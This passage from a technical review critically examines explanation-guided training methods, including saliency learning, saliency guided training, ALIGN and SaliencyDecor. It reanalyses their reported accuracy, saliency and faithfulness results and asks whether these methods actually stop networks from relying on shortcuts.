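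No choice is clearly best. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared averaging over the vector's dimensions with taking its length. Averaging often agreed less well with human marks, and they suggest that it smooths out differences between words. In their overall scores, averaging did much worse than length for gradient × input, but only slightly worse for the plain gradient. Although the sign of gradient × input is more meaningful, the method does not necessarily rank words better.

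The four researchers who proposed saliency learning used gradient × input in their next paper, *Relation Extraction with Explanation* (Shahbazi, Fern and colleagues, 2020). They trained networks to identify the relation between two entities from a set of sentences, and added an irrelevant "distractor" sentence to each set. The loss pushed the distractor's saliency towards zero and below the highest saliency among the real sentences. Like the Ross penalty, this method restricts irrelevant evidence. It also differentiates the raw score, which avoids the side effect of the sigmoid.

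### Four datasets with simulated annotations

Ghaeini and colleagues had no human explanations to train on, so they derived masks from existing labels in two kinds of dataset.

ACE 2005 and Rich ERE 2015 are collections of text in which annotators marked event triggers, the words that express an event, such as "attack" or "divorce". The network predicted whether a sentence contained an event, and the mask marked the triggers.

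The other two datasets come from the Children's Book Test (CBT). Each question gives 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, followed by a sentence with one word missing, and a list of candidate words. The missing word is a named entity in CBT-NE and a common noun in CBT-CN. Ghaeini and colleagues split each passage into sentences, kept those with at least one candidate, and trained the network to decide whether a sentence contained the missing word, using a mask that marked that word.

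Only positive examples have marks, so the penalty applied to about 18% of the training examples in ACE, 44% in ERE, 16% in CBT-NE and 11% in CBT-CN.

Ghaeini et al. used simple convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring words. The CBT network also took the incomplete sentence as a second input, reduced it to a single vector and multiplied that vector into its representation of the first sentence. The penalty applied to three levels of each network: the word embeddings, an intermediate representation with one vector per word, and a decision representation with one number per word. Each level had its own hinge term, but all three used the same mask and the same λ, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.7 across the datasets.

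### Accuracy

Accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall, were higher with saliency learning than with ordinary training on all four datasets. The table lists the results for ordinary training first.

| Dataset | F1 | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 71.3 → 73.0 | 74.4 → 76.9 | 0.03 |
| ERE | 85.8 → 86.6 | 83.1 → 84.0 | 0.03 |
| CBT-NE | 64.3 → 64.7 | 75.5 → 76.5 | 0.0001 |
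| CBT-CN | 42.8 → 43.1 | 77.3 → 77.7 | 0.04 |

The p-values come from a one-sided McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. A two-sided test would roughly double them, and three of the four would then exceed the usual threshold of 0.05. The test compares two trained networks, so it does not measure how much the result would vary if both were retrained from different random starting points. On ACE, the gain in accuracy is about 18 of the 714 test examples.

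Most of the improvement came from precision, which rose on every dataset, while recall fell on all but ERE. On ACE, the counts imply about 22 fewer false alarms and 4 more missed events. The drop in false alarms is slightly surprising, since the penalty never applies to sentences without events, and the paper does not explain how the penalty reduced mistakes on them.

The paper's accuracy figures for CBT are hard to interpret because they do not fit its other numbers. It reports 75.5% on CBT-NE and 77.3% on CBT-CN with ordinary training, but its precision, recall and test-set counts imply about 85% and 88.5%. By the test-set counts, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 82% and 89%. F1 is the better measure, and it rose by less than half a point on both datasets.

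Huang and colleagues later ran saliency learning five times per setting and found no significant gain. F1 on ACE rose from 0.698 to 0.704, with a standard deviation of 0.004 for each method. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, accuracy rose from 0.847 to 0.849 and F1 did not change. They did not replicate the original experiment exactly. Their ACE task was to decide whether each word was a trigger, and their mask was much less precise because it marked any word that had been a trigger anywhere in the training set. They attribute the small gains to the quality of the automatic marks. Still, the results give little reason to expect a reliable improvement in accuracy on ordinary test data.

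### Saliency accuracy

To check whether the maps had changed, Ghaeini and colleagues defined saliency accuracy as the percentage of marked positions with a positive gradient. They measured it at all three levels of the network:

| Dataset | Word embeddings | Intermediate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 61.6 → 99.3 | 66.1 → 77.9 | 63.3 → 65.5 |
| ERE | 51.6 → 99.8 | 56.7 → 77.5 | 44.4 → 51.8 |
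| CBT-NE | 52.3 → 98.2 | 65.4 → 98.3 | 68.8 → 95.6 |
| CBT-CN | 47.8 → 99.1 | 53.7 → 98.9 | 45.2 → 97.1 |

They conclude from these figures that the network "learns to focus on the right part of the data", but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. Saliency accuracy measures the sign of the gradient on marked words, which is exactly what the loss trains. A score near 100% shows that the optimisation worked and that the effect carried over to test examples, but not how large the gradients on marked words are or whether unmarked words have larger ones. The three-feature model with a marked weight of 0.1, for example, would have a saliency accuracy of 100%.

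The figures for ordinary training also suggest that the sign of a word's summed gradient is a poor measure of how much a network depends on that word. At the word level, the figures are mostly close to 50%, as if the signs were random. Yet the ordinarily trained CBT-CN network clearly uses the marked words, since removing them eliminates more than half of its correct positive answers. One would expect this mismatch if the sign partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

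On ACE, saliency accuracy at the decision level hardly improved, although the loss included a term for that level. One possible reason is that the hinge loss does not penalise a gradient of exactly zero, whereas saliency accuracy counts it as a failure. Training made almost all the word-level gradients on marked words non-negative, but it did not make the corresponding positions contribute positively near the output.

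### Removing the marked words

The removal test is more informative because it measures changes in predictions instead of gradients. Ghaeini and colleagues deleted the marked words from positive test examples and measured how far the true positive rate fell, as a percentage of its original value. The rate should fall further for a network that depends more on these words. The table adds the fall in percentage points, calculated from the rates before and after removal.

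| Dataset | Training | Rate before | Rate after | Relative fall | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | ordinary | 77.5% | 52.2% | 32.6% | 25.3 |
| ACE | saliency learning | 76.1% | 45.0% | 40.9% | 31.1 |
| ERE | ordinary | 86.6% | 73.2% | 15.4% | 13.4 |
| ERE | saliency learning | 87.3% | 70.6% | 19.1% | 16.7 |
| CBT-NE | ordinary | 76.3% | 30.2% | 60.4% | 46.1 |
| CBT-NE | saliency learning | 74.5% | 28.5% | 61.8% | 46.0 |
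| CBT-CN | ordinary | 39.0% | 16.6% | 57.4% | 22.4 |
| CBT-CN | saliency learning | 38.9% | 15.4% | 60.4% | 23.5 |

The relative fall was larger with saliency learning on every dataset, so the method probably increased the networks' dependence on the marked words. But this effect is much smaller than the change in saliency accuracy. On CBT-NE, word-level saliency accuracy rose by 46 points, while the relative fall rose by only 1.4. In absolute terms, the two networks' rates fell by almost exactly the same amount, and the relative falls differ only because the saliency-trained network started from a lower rate.

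The difference is clearest on ACE, though it rests on 293 positive examples. After removal, the ordinary network still found an event in about 153 of them and the saliency-trained network in about 132. The paper reports no significance test for this comparison.

Nearly half of the ACE sentences were still classified as containing an event after their triggers were removed. Ghaeini and colleagues point out that other words in a sentence often relate to the event without being annotated as triggers. That explanation is reasonable, but a network that relied on a shortcut would give the same result, because the test removes the evidence and leaves any shortcut in place. In the CBT data, by contrast, a sentence without the missing word is no longer a positive example, so an ideal network would classify none of these sentences as positive.

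None of these experiments removed a misleading cue or tested on data from a different source. So saliency learning has no result like the one on Decoy MNIST, where accuracy recovered on a test set in which the shortcut no longer worked.

### Correct saliency with wrong predictions

The paper's appendix shows the six most salient words in each of 23 positive sentences from ACE and ERE, for an ordinary network and a saliency-trained one. In seven sentences, both networks correctly found an event, but only the saliency-trained network gave high scores to the triggers. In three others, only the saliency-trained network found the event, and it also highlighted the right words.

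In four other sentences, both networks gave the trigger a high score but still predicted no event. One is about aircraft that "bombed" Iraqi tanks, and another is about a resignation that had been long expected. Ghaeini and colleagues acknowledge that high saliency for important words does not guarantee a positive prediction. For example, a word can raise the probability of an event from 0.2 to 0.4 and leave the prediction at "no".

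In three more sentences, only the ordinary network predicted correctly, but its most salient words were not the triggers. Ghaeini and colleagues call such predictions unreliable because the explanation does not support them. This assumes that the saliency map would have shown any use of the trigger and that the mask marks all the valid evidence.

They also suggest that the saliency-trained network is more reliable because it did not predict an event when it failed to highlight the marked words. Only two of the sentences support this, and in one of them the ordinary network correctly found the event. Across all 23 sentences, the saliency-trained network was wrong nine times and the ordinary network eight times. The sentences are illustrations and not a random sample, so these totals are weak evidence about accuracy, but the examples show that a network can produce a plausible map with a wrong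 prediction, or an implausible map with a correct one.

### What human rationales would add

Triggers and gold answers are precise, but they are not explanations that someone gave for a particular decision. In a study of *D-REX* (2021), a system that extracts relations from dialogue, crowd-workers preferred the system's explanation outright in 12% of the cases where it differed from the annotated trigger. A human rationale, the set of words that a person marks as the reason for a label, could include the evidence they preferred.

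It could also take account of context. Huang and colleagues discuss a positive film review that begins "Painful to watch" and then praises the film's "riveting" performances. An automatic mask based on a list of emotional words marks both "painful" and "riveting". A human expert gave "painful" an importance of only 0.1, against 0.9 for "riveting", and also marked "but" and "rewarded", which the list missed. Saliency learning is especially vulnerable to such errors in the automatic mask, because the hinge loss would require "painful" to support a positive rating. This may be one reason the method had little effect on SST.

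Annotators can disagree about which words are evidence. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) includes a word if at least half of the annotators who gave rationales selected it. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compared two other rules on a hate-speech dataset, marking either every word that any annotator chose or only the words that all of them chose. They trained the networks' attention weights, rather than their gradients, to match the marks. The wider masks mostly gave larger relative gains, up to 22%, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that including disputed words helps. But the baselines differed between the two versions, even though the texts and labels were the same. For the network with the 22% gain, the final F1 was about 0.61 with the wider masks and 0.62 with the narrower ones, so the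 advantage seems to come from a weaker baseline.

Human marks did not guarantee an improvement either. Kamp and colleagues tested four networks on a dataset of sentence pairs with human rationales and about 549,000 training examples, and none had a higher average F1 after training on the marks. One of their largest gains, 14%, came when a network had to recognise arguments on topics absent from its training data. The marks in that test were repurposed labels, much like the triggers in saliency learning.

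Training on rationales may matter most for results on new kinds of data. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested several losses that align a network's importance scores with human marks, across two tasks and six datasets. The losses had little effect on test data from the same source as the training data, but some produced large gains on datasets the network had not seen. Joshi and colleagues list saliency learning among the methods that had been evaluated mainly on data from the training source, where a shortcut would still work.

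Human marks can also be used to test a network rather than train it. Shahbazi and colleagues trained on automatically generated distractors but annotated the real test sentences by hand, then measured how well each network's scores ranked supporting sentences above irrelevant ones. For their best network's confident correct predictions, training with distractors raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.49 when they scored sentences by gradient × input, the measure used in the loss. When they scored each sentence by how much removing it changed the output, the correlation went from 0.24 to 0.23.

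## Ismail et al. (2021): masking low-gradient inputs without human annotation

Most datasets have labels but no annotations showing the evidence for them, so methods that need an annotation mask are hard to apply widely. In saliency guided training, Ismail and colleagues use the network's own gradients instead of an annotator.

Ismail et al. mainly wanted cleaner saliency maps, rather than better model behaviour. The input gradient of an ordinary network can fluctuate sharply when the input changes slightly, so the maps often look noisy. Earlier remedies changed how the map was calculated and left the network as it was. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a path from an uninformative reference, such as a black image, to the input. Ismail et al. instead change the network so that such methods produce less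 noisy maps.

### The algorithm

For each minibatch, training goes through four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's output f(X) with respect to every feature of the input X.
2. Sort the features by gradient and replace the lowest k, which gives a masked input X̃.
3. Run the network on X̃ as well as on X.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss L(f(X), y) + λ · KL(f(X) ‖ f(X̃)).

Here L is the cross-entropy on the original input and its label y. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the network's output distribution on the masked input differs from its output distribution on the original. If the network gives class j a probability of p_j on the original input and q_j on the masked one, the divergence is Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j), which is zero when the two outputs are identical. Training computes a new mask at each step, so the masked features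 can change as the network learns. Ismail and colleagues used λ = 1 in all their experiments.

The method uses input gradients to choose which features to mask, but they do not appear in its loss. The weights affect X̃ only through that choice, and a tiny change in the weights leaves it the same unless two features swap places in the ranking. The derivative of X̃ with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, so training needs no double backpropagation. By making the output insensitive to replacing low-ranked features, the KL term should indirectly make the gradients on those features small.

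Saliency guided training can penalise reliance on a shortcut that the Ross penalty misses. If a network responds to a shortcut x through 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x), the gradient at x = 1 is zero, so the Ross penalty has no effect. Saliency guided training would rank the shortcut near the bottom because of that zero gradient, and replace it. If the replacement were 0, the output would drop from 1 to 0, and the KL term would penalise the change.

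The method is also slower than ordinary training, even though it avoids double backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 24 seconds with ordinary training and 75 with saliency guided training. The number of epochs rose from 118 to 124, so total training time went from about 47 minutes to 155. A threefold slowdown is about what one would expect, because each step needs a forward and backward pass to rank the features, then another for the original input and another for the masked one. The method also doubles the memory needed for each batch.

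Ismail and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an already trained network instead, which took 70 epochs on CIFAR-10. At 75 seconds per epoch, this adds about 88 minutes to the original training, so it mainly saves time for people who already have a trained network.

### Replacing the masked features

The method replaces each masked pixel in an image with a random value from the range of its colour channel, and each masked value in a time series with a random value from its feature's range. Ismail and colleagues masked half of the pixels in every image dataset. They suggest masking a larger share when more of the input is irrelevant, as in MNIST, where most pixels are background.

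Text has no obvious equivalent of a random pixel value. Ismail and colleagues tried five ways to mask a low-scoring word: deleting it, or replacing it with an unknown-word marker, a separator marker, a random word, or the previous high-scoring word. The last worked best on their three datasets. If "brilliant" and "slow" are the high-scoring words in "brilliant acting in a slow film", the masked text becomes "brilliant brilliant brilliant brilliant slow slow". This keeps the length of the text and repeats the words the network is already most sensitive to, but the result is unlike anything a person would write.

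Like saliency learning, the method sums the gradients across each word's embedding. It ranks words by these sums, so which words it masks also depends partly on the embedding's arbitrary coordinates.

### Signed or absolute gradients

The "lowest" gradients could be the most negative ones or the ones closest to zero. The paper's notation sorts gradients from the smallest value without taking absolute values. Taken literally, this means the method masks the features with the most negative gradients first. But one of the paper's captions treats features with near-zero gradients as uninformative and features at both extremes as informative, which only makes sense if the ranking ignores signs.

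Whether inputs are ranked by signed or absolute gradient can matter a great deal when half of an image is masked. In a picture of a 3, the dark gaps on the left distinguish it from an 8. Brightening them would lower the score for 3, so their gradients should be strongly negative. Signed ranking would fill these gaps with random values and train the network to ignore them, whereas absolute ranking would keep them.

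Later versions, including *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (Lavaei, Beigzad and colleagues, 2025) and SaliencyDecor (discussed below), mask features whose gradients are small in absolute value. Captum, the library Ismail and colleagues used for their saliency methods, also returns absolute gradients by default, although users can turn this off. Ranking by absolute value fits the method's stated purpose better, because a feature with a large negative gradient is still relevant.

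### Sharper maps of the wrong feature

If k = 1 and masking sets a feature to 0, neither ranking removes the shortcut in the three-feature model. The gradients of p are 0.298 for the shortcut, −0.149 for the true evidence and 0.075 for the background.

| Ranking | Masked feature | p before | p after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3, background | 0.818 | 0.731 | 0.021 |
| Signed | 2, true evidence | 0.818 | 0.924 | 0.060 |

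The shortcut has the largest gradient under either ranking, so it stays in the masked input. With absolute ranking, the KL term's derivative is 0.075 with respect to the background's weight and −0.012 with respect to each of the other two weights. Gradient descent on this term therefore lowers the background's weight, as intended, but slightly raises the shortcut's. With signed ranking, the term moves the true evidence's weight from −1 towards 0. At 0, the evidence would no longer count against the right answer, but the model would ignore it.

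If absolute ranking eventually brings the background's weight to 0 and leaves the others at 2 and −1, the map becomes cleaner, with one feature fewer. Removing the shortcut then lowers p from 0.731 to 0.269, so comprehensiveness improves from 0.440 to 0.462. Keeping only the shortcut raises p to 0.881, so sufficiency improves from −0.063 to −0.150. Both faithfulness scores improve, but the model gets worse on data without the shortcut, where the probability it gives the correct label falls from 0.378 to 0.269.

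A larger k would not help. With k = 2 and absolute ranking, the method masks everything except the shortcut and trains the model to reproduce its full output from the shortcut alone.

Saliency guided training can therefore produce a sharper saliency map that highlights the wrong feature. It discourages the network from using a shortcut only if the shortcut is among the k features with the lowest gradients, which is unlikely if the network relies on it heavily. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) adds the goal of eliminating shortcuts and combines the masking with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead the network. It still masks features with gradients near zero.

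### Image maps and the MNIST removal test

Ismail and colleagues compared maps from ordinary and saliency guided training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and BIRD, a dataset of photographs of 260 bird species. After saliency guided training, the maps highlighted the object more and the background less. On each dataset, most gradients were close to zero, and the gap between them and the largest gradients was wider than after ordinary training.

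Ismail et al. scaled the gradients of each example to lie between −1 and 1, so the plots show how concentrated the gradients are but not how large they are. A concentrated map is easier to look at, but the toy model shows that it may not highlight the right evidence. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST, from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 96.9% on BIRD.

Ismail et al. ranked the pixels of MNIST images by saliency, replaced the highest-ranked ones with the black background color, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster after saliency guided training for every gradient-based method they tried. With the plain input gradient, the area under the accuracy curve (smaller is better) was 3,360 for ordinary training, 2,259 for fine-tuning and 1,818 for full saliency guided training, 46% less than for ordinary training.

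This is better evidence than the pictures because it depends on the network's predictions. However, the two curves come from different networks as well as different maps. A steeper fall could mean that the map finds the important pixels more reliably, or that the network now depends on fewer pixels and has fewer others to use when those are removed. Either way, the map matches the network better. None of the three image datasets had a planted shortcut, so the test cannot show whether the network relies on the right pixels.

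### The case against ROAR

Ismail and colleagues ran this test only on MNIST. They argue that removal tests are unreliable unless one knows what an uninformative feature looks like, and MNIST, with its black background, was the only one of their image datasets that met this condition.

Their argument builds on earlier work by Hooker and colleagues, who pointed out that deleting features creates images unlike the training data, so a fall in accuracy may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the highest-scored features from the dataset and trains a new network on what remains. Because the new network is trained on images with these deletions, a fall in accuracy should reflect missing information.

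Ismail and colleagues object to retraining because datasets are redundant, so the retrained network can find other features and regain its accuracy. They compared three versions of the test on a network trained normally on MNIST: replacing pixels with black, replacing them with the mean pixel value, and replacing them with the mean and retraining. They treated the curve for black pixels as the ground truth, and neither version that used the mean produced a similar curve.

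The objection about redundancy is sound if we want to know what a particular network uses. An ordinary network trained on Decoy MNIST, for example, relies heavily on the grey square, so a perfect saliency map would highlight it. But if ROAR removed the square and retrained, the new network would learn the digits and should be about as accurate as on the original MNIST. The square would wrongly appear to have hardly mattered, because ROAR measures what information the data still contain, not what the original network used.

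Using black as the ground truth is harder to justify. Black pixels are common in MNIST, but they can be informative, like the gaps in a 3. Blacking out the left side of an 8 leaves something close to a 3, so the replacement can add evidence for another class. A digit missing its most important strokes is also not a typical MNIST image. The disagreement between the three curves shows that the tests measure different things, but it doesn't show that black is the correct replacement.

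The argument also applies to the paper's own results on text, where no replacement is known to be uninformative and the test removes words instead.

### Text: the ERASER scores

ERASER is a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. It includes human rationales, so it can test plausibility as well as faithfulness. Ismail and colleagues used only its two faithfulness measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They calculated each with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and combined the results into one score.

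Ismail et al. trained a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, on three datasets. Movie Reviews contains positive and negative film reviews. In FEVER, the network classifies whether a text supports or refutes a claim, and in e-SNLI, it classifies how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. During training, the method masked 60% of the words in Movie Reviews, 80% in FEVER and 70% in e-SNLI. The table gives the scores for ordinary training first, then for saliency guided training. In the rows labelled "random", the words were given random scores.

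| Dataset | Word scores from | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Gradient | 0.200 → 0.240 | 0.042 → 0.013 |
| Movies | Integrated Gradients | 0.265 → 0.306 | 0.054 → 0.002 |
| Movies | SmoothGrad | 0.198 → 0.256 | 0.034 → 0.008 |
| Movies | Random | 0.056 | 0.294 |
| FEVER | Gradient | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| FEVER | Integrated Gradients | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.005 → 0.004 |
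| FEVER | SmoothGrad | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.006 → 0.006 |
| FEVER | Random | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| e-SNLI | Gradient | 0.117 → 0.126 | 0.420 → 0.387 |
| e-SNLI | Integrated Gradients | 0.099 → 0.104 | 0.461 → 0.419 |
| e-SNLI | SmoothGrad | 0.117 → 0.118 | 0.476 → 0.455 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.058 | 0.366 |

Saliency guided training clearly improves both measures on the film reviews with all three attribution methods. On FEVER, every score is so close to zero that the comparison means little. Removing the highest-scored words lowers the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average, and saliency guided training changes the scores by at most 0.001.

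On both FEVER and e-SNLI, random scores have better sufficiency than any of the saliency maps, before or after saliency guided training, meaning that randomly selected words preserved the prediction better than the words the map ranked highest. Ismail and colleagues suggest that the scores suffer because the test removes so much of the text. An average e-SNLI example has only 16 words, so the top 10% is one or two. But the random selections are just as short, so length alone cannot explain why they do better. One possible reason is that the label in e-SNLI depends on how two sentences relate, and a single prominent word contains little of that relation but may still strongly affect the output.

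The improvements in sufficiency are also less impressive than they look, because sufficiency closely resembles what the loss trains. The KL term compares the output on the full text with the output after the lowest-ranked words are replaced. Sufficiency makes nearly the same comparison, but it deletes those words and usually keeps fewer words overall. On film reviews, training keeps the top 40% of words and the test keeps between 1% and 50%. As with the saliency accuracy of Ghaeini and colleagues, a better score mainly shows that the optimisation worked and carried over to test data. It is somewhat more informative that the improvement also carried over to Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which the method does not use for masking.

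Comprehensiveness is better evidence, since training never removes the highest-ranked words. On film reviews, it rose by about 15% to 30%, depending on the attribution method. The network probably came to depend more on the words its maps highlight. The size of that change is harder to judge because the paper gives only one set of random scores, not one for each network, and saliency guided training might also change how a network responds to losing arbitrary words.

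Accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets. The largest gain was on film reviews, from 88.9% to 89.8%, or about two more reviews classified correctly out of the 200 in the test set.

### Time series with known informative features

The time-series experiments come closest to testing the saliency maps against a correct answer. Ismail and colleagues used ten synthetic datasets, in which each example is a grid of 50 time steps by 50 features. They added 1 to a block of cells in one class and subtracted 1 from the same block in the other, so only those cells contained information about the label. The datasets differ in the size, shape and position of the block.

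Ismail et al. trained four kinds of network on each dataset: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention over its inputs, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a Transformer. They then applied six attribution methods and measured precision (how much of the highly scored area was informative) and recall (how much of the informative area had high scores), both relative to a random ranking. This gives 60 comparisons per network and measure. The table shows in how many of them saliency guided training improved the result.

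| Network | Precision improved | Recall improved |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 32 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| LSTM with input attention | 52 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| TCN | 45 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Transformer | 18 of 60 | 28 of 60 |

TCNs and LSTMs with input attention improved in most cases. For the plain gradient of the TCN, average precision over the ten datasets rose from 0.106 to 0.169 above random. But on one dataset, where the position of the block in time mattered, all six methods lost precision, and DeepSHAP's score fell from 0.237 to 0.035.

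Transformers more often got worse. The average precision of their plain gradient fell from 0.054 below random to 0.062 below. Recall improved in fewer than half of the Transformer comparisons, although Ismail and colleagues summarise these results as better recall without better precision. For ordinary LSTMs, precision improved about half the time and usually stayed below random.

Every network classified at least 99% of the test examples correctly, so these differences concern only the maps. The differences do not measure faithfulness directly, because the maps are scored against the cells that contain information, which may not be the cells the network uses. A block can contain up to 900 informative cells, and a network that needs only some of them could have a faithful map with low recall.

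The share of masked features also varied from 2% to 90% across datasets and networks. If Ismail and colleagues chose these values using precision and recall, the gains would be larger than a user could expect on real data, where nobody knows which cells are informative.

### ALIGN: learning the mask

If the network's own gradients are a poor guide to which inputs are irrelevant, a second network could learn the mask instead. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose such a method, ALIGN, in *From Attribution to Action*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference. It trains a classifier together with a small convolutional network, the masker, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1.

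Let M be the mask and f_y the classifier's probability for the correct label. The masker tries to bring the difference

f_y(x · M) − f_y(x · (1 − M))

as close to 1 as possible. The classifier should therefore be confident when it sees only the masked-in region and unsure when it sees only the rest. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier has its own loss, which rewards correct labels and agreement between its saliency map and the mask. A third part mixes pairs of images from the same class and encourages consistent predictions and maps. The classifier first trains without the masker for 200 iterations, and then the two take turns.

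ALIGN uses Grad-CAM maps instead of input gradients. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a late layer's activations by its average gradient and adds up the results, which gives a coarser map of image regions.

The masker learns from labels and the classifier, so it has no independent way to recognise a shortcut. If the classifier's confidence is high with a watermark and low without it, a mask over the watermark satisfies the main term. The term that rewards small masks also favours a compact shortcut over a large object.

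Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, a set of four photograph collections, and on Terra Incognita, which has images of animals from four camera locations. Saliency guided training was one of their baselines, so their results are also an outside test of it. The table counts how often one method beat another. The first three rows use test images from the same collection or location as the training images, and the last two use images from a different one.

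| Measure | Cases | Saliency guided beats ordinary | ALIGN beats ordinary | ALIGN beats saliency guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same source | 8 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Sufficiency, same source | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Comprehensiveness, same source | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Accuracy, new source (VLCS) | 12 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Accuracy, new source (Terra Incognita) | 12 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

On images from the same source, saliency guided training had lower accuracy than ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets, and worse sufficiency and comprehensiveness on five. On LabelMe, one of the VLCS collections, its sufficiency was 26.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for ordinary training. The comparison is not entirely fair to the method, because these scores use Grad-CAM maps, while saliency guided training masks by input gradient and ALIGN trains on Grad-CAM maps directly. ALIGN's masker also optimises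 something very close to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so its good scores on these measures partly result from its loss.

Accuracy on new sources is the more useful result because backgrounds and other cues change there. ALIGN's gains on VLCS were sometimes large. When trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101, it reached 96.6%, compared with 91.9% for saliency guided training and 90.0% for ordinary training. But its advantage disappeared on Terra Incognita. When trained on location 43 and tested on location 100, it reached 29.5%, compared with 51.3% for saliency guided training and 38.5% for ordinary training. Across both datasets, ALIGN beat saliency guided training in half of the 24 cases. Hong and colleagues' claim that ALIGN consistently outperforms the baselines on new sources therefore does not hold for Terra Incognita.

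It is also unclear how much the learned mask contributes. Hong and colleagues tried replacing it with the brightness of the image, which has no particular connection to the label. On the VOC2007 collection, this version reached 86.90% accuracy, compared with 86.91% for ALIGN. The learned mask was better on the other three VLCS collections, by 0.1 to 2.4 points.

### SaliencyDecor: reducing correlation between features

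Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *SaliencyDecor*, keep the masking and also change the network's internal representation. They argue that when several internal features encode the same information, gradients spread across all of them, which blurs the saliency map. Their method decorrelates the features of an intermediate layer within groups of 64 and adds a penalty for any correlation that remains.

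The rest of the loss is the same as in saliency guided training, except that 25% of the features are masked instead of 50%, and the KL term has a weight of 0.1 instead of 1.

Karkehabadi and colleagues repeated the removal test on MNIST. The area under the accuracy curve was 5,353 for ordinary training, 4,459 for saliency guided training (17% lower) and 3,707 for the new method, SaliencyDecor (31% lower). Ismail and colleagues had found a 46% reduction for saliency guided training. The two studies used different networks, so their areas are not comparable, but the benefit of saliency guided training evidently depends on the setup.

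The accuracy results also suggest a higher cost than the original paper did:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Saliency guided | SaliencyDecor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small CNN | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | 73.5% | 73.0% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 95.1% |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 94.7% | 96.2% |
| Birds, CNN or ResNet | 93.6% | 94.3% | 95.2% |
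| Tiny ImageNet, DeiT-Tiny | 72.4% | 72.9% | 73.1% |

Saliency guided training lost 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a standard image network, where Ismail and colleagues had reported a loss of only 0.5. SaliencyDecor matched or exceeded ordinary training in every test.

The source of that gain is hard to identify. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy. Feature decorrelation alone reached only 81.4% and saliency guided training alone 92.8%, but combining them reached 95.1%. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that the two parts work together. Milder masking may also have helped, since SaliencyDecor's accuracy fell to 94.75% when it masked half of the features. That was still about two points above saliency guided training, so the share of features masked does not explain the whole difference.

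These component tests measured accuracy but not map quality, so they do not show whether decorrelation made the maps sharper. Karkehabadi and colleagues also did not test the method on data with a known shortcut. SaliencyDecor's masking step still keeps the features with the largest gradients, and decorrelating a layer gives the network no information about which of those features are misleading.

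## Later versions of the Ross penalty

The Ross penalty measures gradients only at the training examples, so it can miss a shortcut whose gradient is zero at all of them.

Suppose the shortcut is a single number x, equal to 0 in every training example of one class and 1 in every example of the other. Two ReLU units can turn it into the score

s(x) = 10·max(0, x − 0.4) − 10·max(0, x − 0.6)

This score is 0 until x reaches 0.4, rises with a slope of 10 to reach 2 at x = 0.6, and then stays at 2. Its gradient, and so the penalty, is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, even though the shortcut alone moves the score from 0 to 2.

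A smoother network limits how much the score can rise between two points where its slope must be zero. If the points are one unit apart and the slope can change by at most c per unit of x, the slope can reach at most c/2 midway between them, so the score can rise by at most c/4. Weight decay encourages such smoothness, but it also makes the network respond less sharply to real evidence.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues make this argument for Gaussian processes, a family of regression models with an explicit setting for smoothness. They also show the problem in a small network with one relevant and one irrelevant input feature. With the Ross penalty, the network ignored the irrelevant feature near the training points, but its decision boundary still varied with that feature elsewhere. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

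### Replacing the input gradient

Several researchers kept the idea of an explanation loss but changed the attribution method. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, use contextual decomposition, which splits each layer's output into a part from a chosen group of features and a part from everything else, and carries both through to the logits. The loss pushes the group's part towards a target, which is zero for an irrelevant group. All of this happens in the forward pass, so training needs no double backpropagation. The drawback, according to *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), is that each type of layer needs its own decomposition rule, which may rule out some architectures.

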